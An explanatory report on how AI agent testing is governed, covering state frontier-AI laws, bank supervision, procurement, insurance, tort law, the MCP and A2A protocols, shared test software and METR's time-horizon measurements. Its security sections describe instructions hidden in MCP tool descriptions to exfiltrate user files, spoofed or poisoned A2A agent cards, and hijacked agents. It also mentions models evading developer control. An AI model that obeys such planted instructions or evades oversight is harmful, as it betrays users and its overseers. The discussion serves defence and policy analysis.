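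The main duties fall on developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold, and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. A model's test scores do not affect whether the laws cover it. The laws deal with "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. None of the three laws covers lesser failures, such as a flight-booking agent regularly overspending.

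Each large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes, among other things, how it decides which abilities would be dangerous, how it assesses whether a model has them, and how it uses third parties to check. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer must therefore disclose the results of its assessment of hacking ability, but the laws do not require it to disclose the scaffold, the token limit or the number of runs.

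| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
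| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In each state, only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. Changes to SB 53 cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by California State Assembly staff. The lower maximum is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. The EU can fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover.

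### How a law can point to standards it does not name

All three laws require the framework to cover how the developer incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". New York's law requires the developer to describe this "in detail". None of the laws lists the standards or requires a developer to adopt a particular one. A developer could write that it had reviewed the ISO/IEC documents on testing and found them unsuitable for its models, and that would arguably count as describing its approach. Following those documents also wouldn't give the developer anything like the EU's presumption of conformity.

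This wording saves legislators from having to amend the law whenever a committee publishes something better. If NIST finishes its guideline on benchmark tests, developers will have to consider whether to take it into account in their frameworks, which they must review at least once a year.

The laws also allow a voluntary federal document to become binding on a developer that chooses to follow it. California's emergency office can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for reporting incidents are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document instead of the state's reporting rules. A developer that then fails to meet the document's standards violates California law, even if the federal agency that wrote the document has no power to enforce it. New York has a similar rule. Illinois lets a designated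 document substitute for its whole Act, but only if the document also requires independent audits.

New York's office can also write regulations to implement the Act, a power that California's law does not give its emergency office. It may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency.

### Why Illinois needs something to audit against

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as part of a broader shift from relying on developers' own reports to having others verify them.

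From January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check whether the developer has complied with the Act's safety and disclosure requirements, which include following its own framework. The auditor must have experience working with experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may forbid copying and require the auditor to read them on its premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

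A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with detailed accounting rules, such as those on when to count a sale as revenue. AI auditors have no comparable rules. Under the Act, they must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but in finance, auditing standards mostly cover how an auditor gathers evidence and reports on it. Standards of that kind can't be used to decide how many attempts an agent should get in a hacking test, or how hard evaluators should try to bring out a dangerous ability. For those decisions, the auditor can rely on little except the developer's own framework.

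Suppose one developer promises in its framework to run every hacking test ten times, but completes only seven runs before a rushed release. Another promises "sufficient" testing and runs each test once. The auditor can easily find that the first developer broke its framework, but will struggle to find fault with the second, which tested less. Breaking a framework can lead to a penalty, so a cautious lawyer might advise the first developer to make its promises vaguer. The law discourages this a little, because a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. An agreed minimum number of runs would help more, since the auditor could then hold both developers to it.

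Such criteria may not be ready in time. NIST's guideline is still a draft, and the International Network's guidance for third-party evaluators leaves out agent tests. ISO/IEC's document on red teaming has until April 2028 to reach its approval vote, three months after the audit duty begins. The first auditors will probably have to write their own criteria. Developers must publish the audit reports, and each report must describe the audit's methodology, so other auditors could copy the methods in the early reports. A few firms might then set the normal practice before any committee has voted on it.

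The audit has limits that better criteria would not remove. The Act does not require the auditor to run any tests on the model, so an auditor could confirm that a hacking test took place without discovering that its grader accepted empty replies. The developer also chooses the auditor and can pick a different one the next year, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. And the Act does not expressly stop an organisation from evaluating a model for a developer and then auditing that developer's evaluations.

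### What bank examiners may ask

Regulators can influence testing without issuing rules. On 4 November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI, including agents. The framework filled a gap left earlier that year, when the OCC replaced its 2011 guidance on managing the risks of banks' models with guidance that leaves out generative and agentic AI.

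The OCC's framework has 16 components, one of which is testing. It gives more weight to the harm a system could do than to its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-following agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. The framework also includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists factors a bank might consider when it classifies a use, including whether an action can be reversed, how much the agent does alone, what it has permission to do, and how it affects customers.

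How much testing an agent needs, and how independent the testers should be, may depend on how much its use matters. A bank could therefore test a payments agent more often than one that answers questions about opening hours, and have a team that did not build the payments agent test it. The OCC also suggests that monitoring cover rare events that could do serious harm as well as average performance. If an agent sends one payment in 10,000 to the wrong account, a test of 500 payments will miss the problem about 95 percent of the time. At a bank that makes 20,000 payments a day, that agent would misdirect about two a day.

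Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC's framework sets no enforceable standards, and that the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Banks will probably read it closely anyway because it shows them what an examiner might ask, as Morrison Foerster tells its clients. An American Banker article on the earlier change to the guidance notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found that the old guidance on models was legally a rule, despite its label. The article also predicted that examiners would keep asking banks how they test generative and agentic AI.

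The OCC intends to update the framework regularly, and it can do so without a vote in Congress or a standards committee. Its examiners can also use their judgement where the text is general, which a company reading a statute cannot safely do. The drawback is that two examiners may expect different tests from similar banks.

### When the government is the customer

A buyer can name a particular test and a pass mark in a contract, which legislators have avoided doing in law. The contract binds only the parties, and the buyer can choose a newer test for the next purchase. The buyer also bears some of the loss if the agent fails, so it has a better claim than a standards committee to decide how much failure to accept.

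CAISI's agreement with the General Services Administration, which NIST describes as a memorandum of understanding, could give the centre's methods some influence over which models federal staff can use on the USAi platform. But a memorandum between two agencies doesn't bind vendors. Vendors would have to meet a test only if the purchasing agency made it a condition of the contract or used the results to choose between bids.

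Suppose a contract requires an agent to complete at least 190 of 200 bookings, or 95 percent. If the bookings succeed or fail independently, an agent with a true success rate of 95 percent will pass only about 58 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 93 percent will pass about one time in six. If the weaker agent's vendor can try three times and submit the best result, its chance of passing rises to about 42 percent. The contract should therefore limit attempts and use enough tasks to distinguish acceptable agents from unacceptable ones. The government would also need to keep the tasks private.

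Federal contracts can also limit the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a developer. A federal agency might therefore be able to use a contract to keep secret some test results that California would otherwise require the developer to publish.

### Certificates and insurance

Private companies and associations also write rules for testing. In 2025 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that arranges insurance for AI agents, launched AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An outside auditor reviews the controls of the company that sells the agent, and technical tests check for problems such as hijacking and harmful outputs. The seller pays for certification, usually because its customers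 want assurance before they buy.

This arrangement creates opposing incentives. A certifier that fails too many paying customers may lose business to a less strict rival. But an insurer that covers a badly tested agent may have to pay for the damage, so it has a reason to want honest tests. This second incentive is weaker if another insurer carries most of the losses, because the organisation that wrote the standard then has less to lose from a lenient certificate.

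Insurers need to know how often an agent fails and how much each failure costs. If an agent makes 100,000 refunds a year, gets one in 1,000 wrong, and loses $80 each time, the expected loss is $8,000 a year, which is easy to insure. Losses from hijacked agents are harder to insure. Some attacks in Gray Swan's competition worked on several models and in many situations, so one new attack could lead hundreds of customers to file claims in the same week. Insurers can't see this risk in an average failure rate, and they can learn little from past claims about attacks nobody has tried yet.

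AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for third-party evaluations, covering the evaluator's independence, its access to the system and the transparency of its work. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluation organisations, wrote it. It contains no agent tests and no pass mark. Funding for third-party evaluations usually comes from the developer or from grants and donations. A developer can decline to rehire a critical evaluator or, even if it isn't paying, refuse the evaluator access next time.

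The evaluators behind AEF-1 have an interest in it too, since better access makes their work easier and their reports more valuable. That is no reason to reject the conditions, because an evaluator with two days and a restricted version of the model is unlikely to find much. But developers and people affected by AI systems have reason to want a say in later versions. Illinois auditors could use conditions like these to judge whether a developer's outside evaluations were informative, although the Act doesn't mention AEF-1 or AIUC-1.

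### Guidelines as evidence in court

Someone harmed by an agent may be able to sue for negligence, which usually means showing that the company failed to take reasonable care. American courts consider what other companies in the industry do, but they don't treat it as decisive. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. Two tugboats without working radios missed warnings of a storm and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owners of these two liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

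The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law that judges often consult, treats industry custom as evidence, but not conclusive evidence, of whether a company was negligent. Following the custom is evidence that the company took care, and departing from it in a way that adds risk is evidence of negligence.

Either side in a lawsuit could also cite a voluntary guideline. A victim's expert witness might point out that the developer didn't check its test for bugs, as NIST recommends. In another case, a developer might defend itself by showing that it followed every practice NIST lists, but a jury could still decide that an agent with control over people's money needed more testing than the guideline recommends. A guideline would probably carry less weight if it were still a draft, like AI 800-2, and more if most companies followed it.

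The state laws leave room for lawsuits under older law, such as negligence. California's SB 53 does not relieve anyone of duties under other laws or limit existing remedies, and the New York and Illinois laws have similar clauses. Legislators in New York and Illinois ruled out private lawsuits for violations of the RAISE Act and the Illinois bill themselves, so victims there would have to rely on the older law. California's and New York's legislators also stated that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. The statement creates no specific duty to test, but a victim's lawyer could quote it.

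In court, the documents written under these laws may matter more than the laws' general language. If a developer promises a test in its framework and never runs it, or an Illinois auditor reports a material deviation, a victim has written evidence to start from. Developers' lawyers will see this too, which gives them another reason to keep frameworks vague.

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in by its agents. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the break-in foreseeable. The case is pending and has not settled whether a court would treat any evaluation guideline as a measure of reasonable care.

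### General laws and empty compliance

Critics of laws like SB 53 argue that a company can comply while changing very little. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compares the law with ten principles for governing AI and finds that it meets them only partially or vaguely. That result depends on the principles chosen, but SB 53's own text supports the criticism. Its opening findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", yet the law sets no common format for test results, so two developers could both report "no catastrophic risk found" after testing of very different quality.

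The main argument against writing a fixed test into law is that it would soon be obsolete. SB 53 offers some evidence for this. Its most important technical number is the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and legislators were unsure how long it would stay useful, so they told California's Department of Technology to review the definition every year from 2027. A named hacking benchmark would probably become outdated faster, as AgentDojo's original attacks did.

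This is a strong argument against naming a test in a statute. As with voluntary guidelines, it is a much weaker argument against making developers disclose how they tested. New York may be able to make developers publish the number of runs, the scaffold and the token limit without a new law, because its office can consider further publication requirements. Developers might dispute whether the office has that power. If the office used it in 2027, the auditors who start work in Illinois in 2028 could compare one developer's testing with another's.

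## How protocols and shared test software become standards through use

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) became a common way to connect AI agents to outside tools without a law, contract or committee vote. Anthropic released it free of charge in November 2024. By December 2025, its software kits had 97 million downloads a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2025), which also lists support in ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, all from Anthropic's competitors. Downloads overstate the number of users because automated systems fetch the same kit repeatedly. The competitors' support is better evidence of adoption, since companies rarely build a rival's design into their main products without good reason.

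Protocols become standards partly because they reduce the amount of connecting code developers have to write. If ten agents each need to use 20 tools, and every pairing needs its own connector, developers have to write 200 connectors. With a shared protocol, they only have to add support for it 30 times, once for each agent and each tool. The protocol is then hard to leave, because a developer that drops it loses all 20 tools until it has written a connector for each, even if its own design is better. Test software spreads in a similar way. A laboratory that adopts a free testing program can run all the tests others have written for it, and would have to rewrite those tests to switch to another program.

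### What the two protocols do

MCP connects an agent to a tool. For the flight-booking agent, it works like this:

1. The airline runs a program called an MCP server, which lists its tools, such as "search flights" and "book flight", and describes what each does and what inputs it needs.
2. The agent's software fetches the list and adds it to the text the model reads.
3. The model chooses a tool and writes the inputs, such as a date and a maximum price.
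4. The agent's software sends the request to the server, which carries it out and returns the result for the model to read.

Agent2Agent (A2A) connects one agent to another. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) explains that developers previously had to write new code for every pair of agents built on different software. With A2A, the flight-booking agent could hand a hotel reservation to a hotel chain's agent:

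1. The hotel's agent publishes an "agent card" at a standard web address, saying what it can do and how to reach it.
2. The booking agent reads the card and sends a request, which becomes a task with its own identifier.
3. The hotel's agent reports its progress, and can pause the task to ask for permission.
4. It sends back the result.

Google published A2A in April 2025 and two months later gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. IBM merged its competing protocol into A2A that August. The first stable version came out in March 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that Huawei's phone assistant uses A2A to pass tasks to agents inside apps, and that WeChat is adding support so people can send messages and make calls through such assistants.

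Anthropic donated MCP in December 2025 to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic set up within the Linux Foundation with OpenAI and the payments company Block. A2A joined the foundation in August 2026. By October the foundation had 305 member organisations, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Reaches 305 Members as Quarterly Counts Diverge* (2026). Its board decides on budgets, members and new projects, but each project controls its own technical direction, so the same people continued to run MCP after it moved to the neutral foundation.

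### How someone changes a protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) had no formal procedure for changes until July 2025, eight months after its release. Its *SEP Guidelines* describes the current procedure. A proposer needs a working prototype and must get the working group for that subject to sponsor the proposal. The Core Maintainers, who steer the project, meet every two weeks and accept the proposal, reject it or return it with comments. To become final, an accepted proposal needs specification text and a complete working example from its author, and a test if it changes how programs visibly behave.

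A researcher can start this process without joining a national standards body or paying for documents. Finding a sponsor may be harder. If a proposal has no sponsor after 180 days, the maintainers close it, though its author can revive it later. According to Model Context Protocol's roadmap, proposals outside the maintainers' priorities also face a longer queue and "a higher bar for justification".

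A2A has a similar route for extensions. Anyone can propose one by explaining why the existing protocol can't do the job, and a maintainer then sponsors it. A committee oversees the work and can remove experimental projects.

### What a test can see

A protocol makes agents easier to test because it defines a readable format for the messages between an agent and the outside world. An evaluator can replace an airline's MCP server with a mock server that offers the same tools, without changing the agent. Each booking request includes its inputs, so a short program can check whether the agent exceeded a $300 budget. Engineers can also put a gateway between the agent and its tools to record requests or block forbidden ones.

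In the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026), Clare Liguori, a maintainer who works at Amazon, described MCP as a "control point" for restricting what agents can do. But an agent that can run commands on a computer may make a booking on an airline's website without using MCP, and a test attached only to MCP would miss it. The maintainers accept that running commands directly suits some work, especially when a user is watching.

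The evaluator sees less when the booking agent delegates the hotel reservation to another company's agent. The request, progress reports and result are visible, but A2A doesn't describe what the hotel's agent does internally, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's guide to the protocol. If that agent booked the wrong dates, the evaluator would also need the hotel chain's records to find out why. Payment authorisation runs through a separate protocol, so a test of overspending has to cover both protocols.

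A2A makes one safety test easier. When an agent needs approval or a credential, it can put the task into a state called "authorisation required". The evaluator can then refuse the request and check that the agent stops. Under the specification, entering this state does not itself grant permission, so an agent that continues without an answer has clearly broken the rules.

The protocol's designers can also remove a feature that tests rely on. Model Context Protocol's list of changes includes a decision to phase out its built-in logging feature. It also documents how to carry tracking information for OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source system for following a request through several programs. Evaluators will have to adapt any tests they built on the old logs, although the project now gives at least 12 months' notice before removing a feature.

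### Conformance tests with a pass mark

A conformance test checks whether software follows a protocol's rules. The rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are written in English, and the developers of each software kit translate them into code. According to MCP's explanation of its testing requirement, tests sometimes reveal disagreements between two supposedly compliant kits. Each new proposal therefore needs a file that matches every "must" and "should" in its text to a check, or explains why there isn't one. Carleton (2026), a Core Maintainer who works at Anthropic, says that the version of 28 July 2026 was the first to require these tests.

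Test results affect a kit's official rank. A top-tier kit must pass every applicable test, and a second-tier kit must pass 80 percent. Model Context Protocol's rules let a working group demote a top-tier kit if any test fails continuously for four weeks.

MCP's maintainers could set a pass mark more easily than people who design hijacking tests can, because each conformance test checks a written rule and nobody has to decide how much harm to accept. The 80 percent threshold is still crude because it gives every test the same weight. With 50 tests, a kit could fail ten and stay in the second tier, even if all ten concerned logins. We also learn little about the agent from a kit's perfect score, because the kit will relay an attacker's hidden instructions as reliably as any other text.

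Benchmark designers could copy MCP's process for disputed tests. A developer who thinks a test contradicts the specification can challenge it, and once a maintainer marks the test as disputed, it doesn't count towards a kit's rank until someone resolves the dispute. If the test and the specification conflict, the specification takes priority. Zhu and colleagues found so many faulty graders that agent benchmarks would benefit from a similar rule giving the written task priority over the grading program.

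A2A also has an official test kit, but services that advertise support for the protocol may not comply with it. The documentation for *a2a-compliance*, an independent checking tool, cites a report by A2A's maintainers that compliance among live services is near zero, although many sites claim support. The tool's developers have an interest in emphasising the problem, but if the report is roughly right, the backing of 150 organisations is better evidence of interest in A2A than of working connections. Part of the cause may be that version 1.0 changed the message format. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, says that this broke every program that read the old messages and that the JavaScript kit took four months to catch up.

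### Security problems and repairs

An agent's model reads the tool descriptions that an MCP server provides, so a malicious server can hide an instruction in them, such as one to send the server the user's private files. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) counted seven peer-reviewed papers on MCP security by April 2026, 17 months after the protocol's release. None of the benchmarks in the survey covered attacks that build up over several sessions. Chu classified the survey's 116 papers alone, so individual counts could be slightly off.

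The July 2026 revision addressed "mix-up" attacks, a problem already familiar from ordinary web logins. An agent often has accounts with many services, and in a mix-up attack a malicious login service tricks the agent's software into handing over a code that an honest service issued. McCaffrey (2026) explains in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* that the software now has to check who issued each response. Judging by its title, the underlying proposal only recommends that login services identify themselves, so the software may sometimes have nothing to check.

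Another addition lets a company decide centrally which MCP servers its employees' agents may use. It came from a draft by a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. According to OpenID Foundation (2026), the MCP community adopted the draft as an extension, and the foundation proposed an event to test whether different companies' products could use it together. A protocol can therefore adopt a formal standard before the standards body has finished it. But MCP's ranking does not require extensions, so a kit can reach the top tier without this control.

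A2A's weak point is the agent card. An attacker can copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address, so that tasks go to the attacker. An attacker can also hide instructions in the card's descriptions. Version 1.0 specifies exactly how to sign a card and verify the signature, so that any change made after signing can be detected. But a valid signature shows only that the holder of a particular key signed the card. As Ghumare points out, the user still has to decide whether to trust the organisation behind that key.

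### Inspect and its shared log

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's free testing software, provides the parts that evaluators would otherwise have to build for every test:

- **Task:** the problems and settings, such as 100 bookings on a mock site.
- **Solver:** the procedure for attempting them, which can be a single prompt or a whole agent with tools.
- **Sandbox:** an isolated environment where the agent's commands can't damage the evaluator's computer.
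- **Scorer:** the program or AI judge that grades each attempt.
- **Log:** a record of the messages, tool calls and scores.

Because these parts are separate, an evaluator can change the model without changing anything else. The American testing centre used Inspect for its extended version of AgentDojo. *EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026) names Inspect among the frameworks that standardise how evaluators run tests and record results.

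Default settings have a lot of influence because they are convenient. Inspect Evals, the institute's public collection, runs AgentDojo with one particular attack unless the user chooses another. It also includes the American command-line tasks by default, which expands the workspace setting from 560 cases to 630. The figures it quotes from the original ranking exclude those tasks, so scores from the default settings aren't quite comparable with them. The collection has only one version of the tasks, so nobody can use it to repeat a measurement made on the 2024 set.

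With a common log format, a program that searches one laboratory's records for cheating can also search another's. If someone discovers a faulty grader, evaluators can regrade old attempts without rerunning the agent, as long as the logs contain everything the new grader needs. Auditors could also learn one format instead of a different one for each developer.

A log still doesn't prove what happened. Bousetouane gives the example of a malicious message in the record, which proves that someone attempted an attack but not that the agent obeyed. He proposes shared rules for what counts as evidence. Under these rules, the result of a tool call counts as evidence of the agent's behaviour only alongside the agent's own request. An AI judge's opinion is enough to have a person review an agent, but not enough by itself to block the agent's release. ProofAgent.ai, where Bousetouane works, publishes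 software for applying the rules. Other evaluators would have to adopt the rules before their results became comparable.

Laboratories that share test software also share its faults. Suppose ten laboratories test the same agent with their own programs, and each result is typically off by four points for unrelated reasons. The average of the ten will typically be off by only 4/√10, or about 1.3 points. If all ten use one program with a fault that lowers scores by four points, the average will be four points too low, and the close agreement between laboratories will make it look trustworthy. The difference between the hijacking rates that the two versions of AgentDojo gave GPT-4o was large, but people could see it only because the original results were still available. For important tests, at least one laboratory should keep a separate version.

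### Giving agents an identity

An agent that logs in with its user's password leaves records that look like the user's own actions. An investigator can't easily tell whether the user or the agent made a payment, and an evaluator can't check whether the agent has fewer permissions than the user. If the agent has its own identity, an evaluator can check that it can book flights but not open salary records, even after an attacker hijacks it.

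In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) published a concept paper, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The paper asks how a company might identify its agents, how existing standards would need to change, and what support companies were seeing for MCP. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the centre was considering MCP alongside established standards such as OAuth, which lets a program act for a user without the user's password. MCP was already a candidate for government guidance 15 months after one company released it, though no standards body had voted on it.

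The project does not cover outside agents from untrusted sources, though Hogan Lovells says later stages might. A2A users will often meet such agents, since the protocol lets an agent delegate work to one it has never dealt with. The OpenID Foundation (2026), whose members work on digital identity, told the government that current identity systems are still maturing and cannot provide control over agents as detailed as people expect.

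In an August blog post based on comments on the concept paper, NIST warned that many of the risky practices it described have troubled identity systems for decades. Captain Compliance's summary of the post, *NIST's Warning on Agentic AI*, gives the example of an agent asking for a password in the conversation, which makes the password part of the text the model reads. The summary notes that MCP's specification warns against this. MCP's developers had also added a way to send the user to a separate web page instead. The summary also argues that asking for approval at every step is not a real control, presumably because people stop reading the requests.

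In October, Booth, Fisher and two colleagues followed this with design tenets for systems that manage agents' identities. The tenets are advisory, so protocol writers can ignore them. Federal agencies also lack a unified system for establishing agents' identities, according to the official Doug Cossa in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

### Speed, and who has control

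MCP's testing requirement was proposed in late March 2026 and first released in late July. The voting and comment periods alone for a full ISO/IEC standard take more than twice as long. The prototype rule also forces designers to find out whether an idea works before others depend on it. The specifications are free, so a student can read them and build a test the same day.

The main objection is that a few companies hold most of the power. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance* gives each of the eight steering committee seats to a named company, including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, SAP and IBM. All eight sell technology, and none is an independent evaluator or consumer group. MCP has no company seats, but its two Lead Maintainers can veto any decision and appoint or remove the Core Maintainers. The four maintainers at the April 2026 roundtable worked for Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft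 and OpenAI.

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) reply that members serve as individuals and keep their roles when they change jobs. MCP's original governance proposal says this should "prevent capture by any single organization". It does stop a company from treating a seat as its property, but the people with the most time for the work will often be those whose employers pay them to do it. MCP's governance page also says that only Lead Maintainers can propose changes to the governance rules, so the other Core Maintainers can't end the veto on their own initiative. Anyone who objects can legally copy and change the protocol, but few people will use a version that existing tools don't support.

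The other objection is that security came late. At the roundtable, Nick Cooper of OpenAI said security and authentication had been among the fastest-changing parts of MCP over the past year. McCaffrey, who works at Microsoft, added that "no one protocol is going to solve all security challenges", and the maintainers pointed to gateways and identity systems as other layers of protection. That is fair, but a gateway can check only what the messages contain, so it has no signature to verify if an agent card is unsigned.

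Late repairs also take effect more slowly. MCP had about 10,000 active servers by the end of 2025, and their operators have to install each fix. The 12-month notice period protects companies and evaluators from sudden changes, but it can keep a weak feature in use for another year.

MCP's maintainers already require every proposal to describe its security implications, but the required tests cover only the proposal's formal requirements. The maintainers could reduce the problem by also asking for a simulated attack for each threat the proposal describes. Carleton (2026) says the conformance tests already simulate some attacks, so the software can run them.

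## Why timing matters to researchers

The European Commission requested standards for the AI Act in May 2023, and the first one gained legal effect about 41 months later, in October 2026. AI systems changed a great deal in far less time. In July 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI released the hardest tier of FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The best AI system at the time solved about 5 percent of the tier. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that leading systems now score too high for it to separate them.

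The tier started out about as hard as experts advise. El Filali and Bedar recommend that leading models score between 0.1 and 10 percent on a new benchmark at first, and they consider a benchmark already dead if those models start at 80 percent. If a committee had begun turning the tier into an ISO standard the day it was released, even the fastest ISO track, which takes 18 months, would have produced the standard in January 2027, four months after Epoch declared the tier saturated.

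Saturation matters less for a test that sets a minimum requirement. If a buyer insists that an agent book 95 percent of flights within budget, most agents passing is good news, and the test still identifies those that don't. A test used to rank the best agents, or to warn people how far a dangerous ability has advanced, is of little use once every agent passes.

### METR's time horizon

A benchmark score can't rise above 100 percent, so it is a poor way to track progress over several years. The evaluator METR instead measures the length of tasks that agents can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 percent time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

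To estimate it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form, the curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = b × (log h − log t),

where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right side is zero and p is 50 percent, so h is the time horizon.

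A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The horizon's 50 percent success rate is also an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also publishes an 80 percent horizon, but not a 99 percent one, which would be closer to what an airline needs. Measuring a 99 percent horizon would take many more tasks, and faulty tasks would distort the result more.

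METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the time horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. The 131-day figure is probably the best guide to recent progress, because the 89-day figure covers a short period and has no published margin of error.

These figures have since become harder to update. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the others. The title of METR's November update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and adds that they "are getting harder to measure".

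### What 41 months of growth would mean

If the time horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(41/d) over the 41 months the first European standard took.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 41 months | Growth | A one-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 5.9 | about 58-fold | 58 hours |
| 4 months | 10.3 | about 1,200-fold | 1,200 hours, or 30 working weeks |
| 89 days | 14 | about 17,000-fold | 17,000 hours, or eight working years |

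The growth estimate is very sensitive to the doubling time. METR rounds its long-run figure of 196 days to seven months, but it is closer to six and a half. Using the exact figure raises the growth from 58-fold to about 83-fold.

Measured horizons grew roughly 200-fold in under three years. METR puts the horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4, released two months before the Commission's request, at 3.5 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true growth could be anywhere from about 90-fold to 1,100-fold, even if the GPT-4 figure is exact.

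Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. A model with about half that horizon came out within weeks, and by early March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. A committee choosing tasks in 2026 to challenge agents in 2029 has to forecast three years ahead, which is harder.

Any projection assumes that the trend will continue and that each doubling is an equal step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the second assumption with results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours,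 although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 started near the beginning of the easier range, so part of the 200-fold growth took relatively little improvement in ability.

The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous blogger's reanalysis, found that including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10 percent. If METR overestimates every horizon by the same factor, the growth rate stays the same. METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could bias the growth rate, but this hasn't been tested.

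The projection is also weak evidence about work unlike METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolation predicts. METR says that agents do worse on messier tasks and that horizons differ greatly between fields. The 58-fold and 1,200-fold figures are therefore a warning to people who write software and security tests, but they don't show that a flight-booking agent will improve that much by the time a standard for it comes out.

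### When research can still change a text

Researchers have the most influence before a standards body or agency decides what a document will cover. NIST has already excluded specific test methods from its zero draft on testing, so a researcher who invents a better hijacking test next year can improve only that document's general advice. To affect the scope, the researcher would have had to answer an early request for evidence, attend a workshop or, for an ISO/IEC standard, join a national committee before the vote on the proposal.

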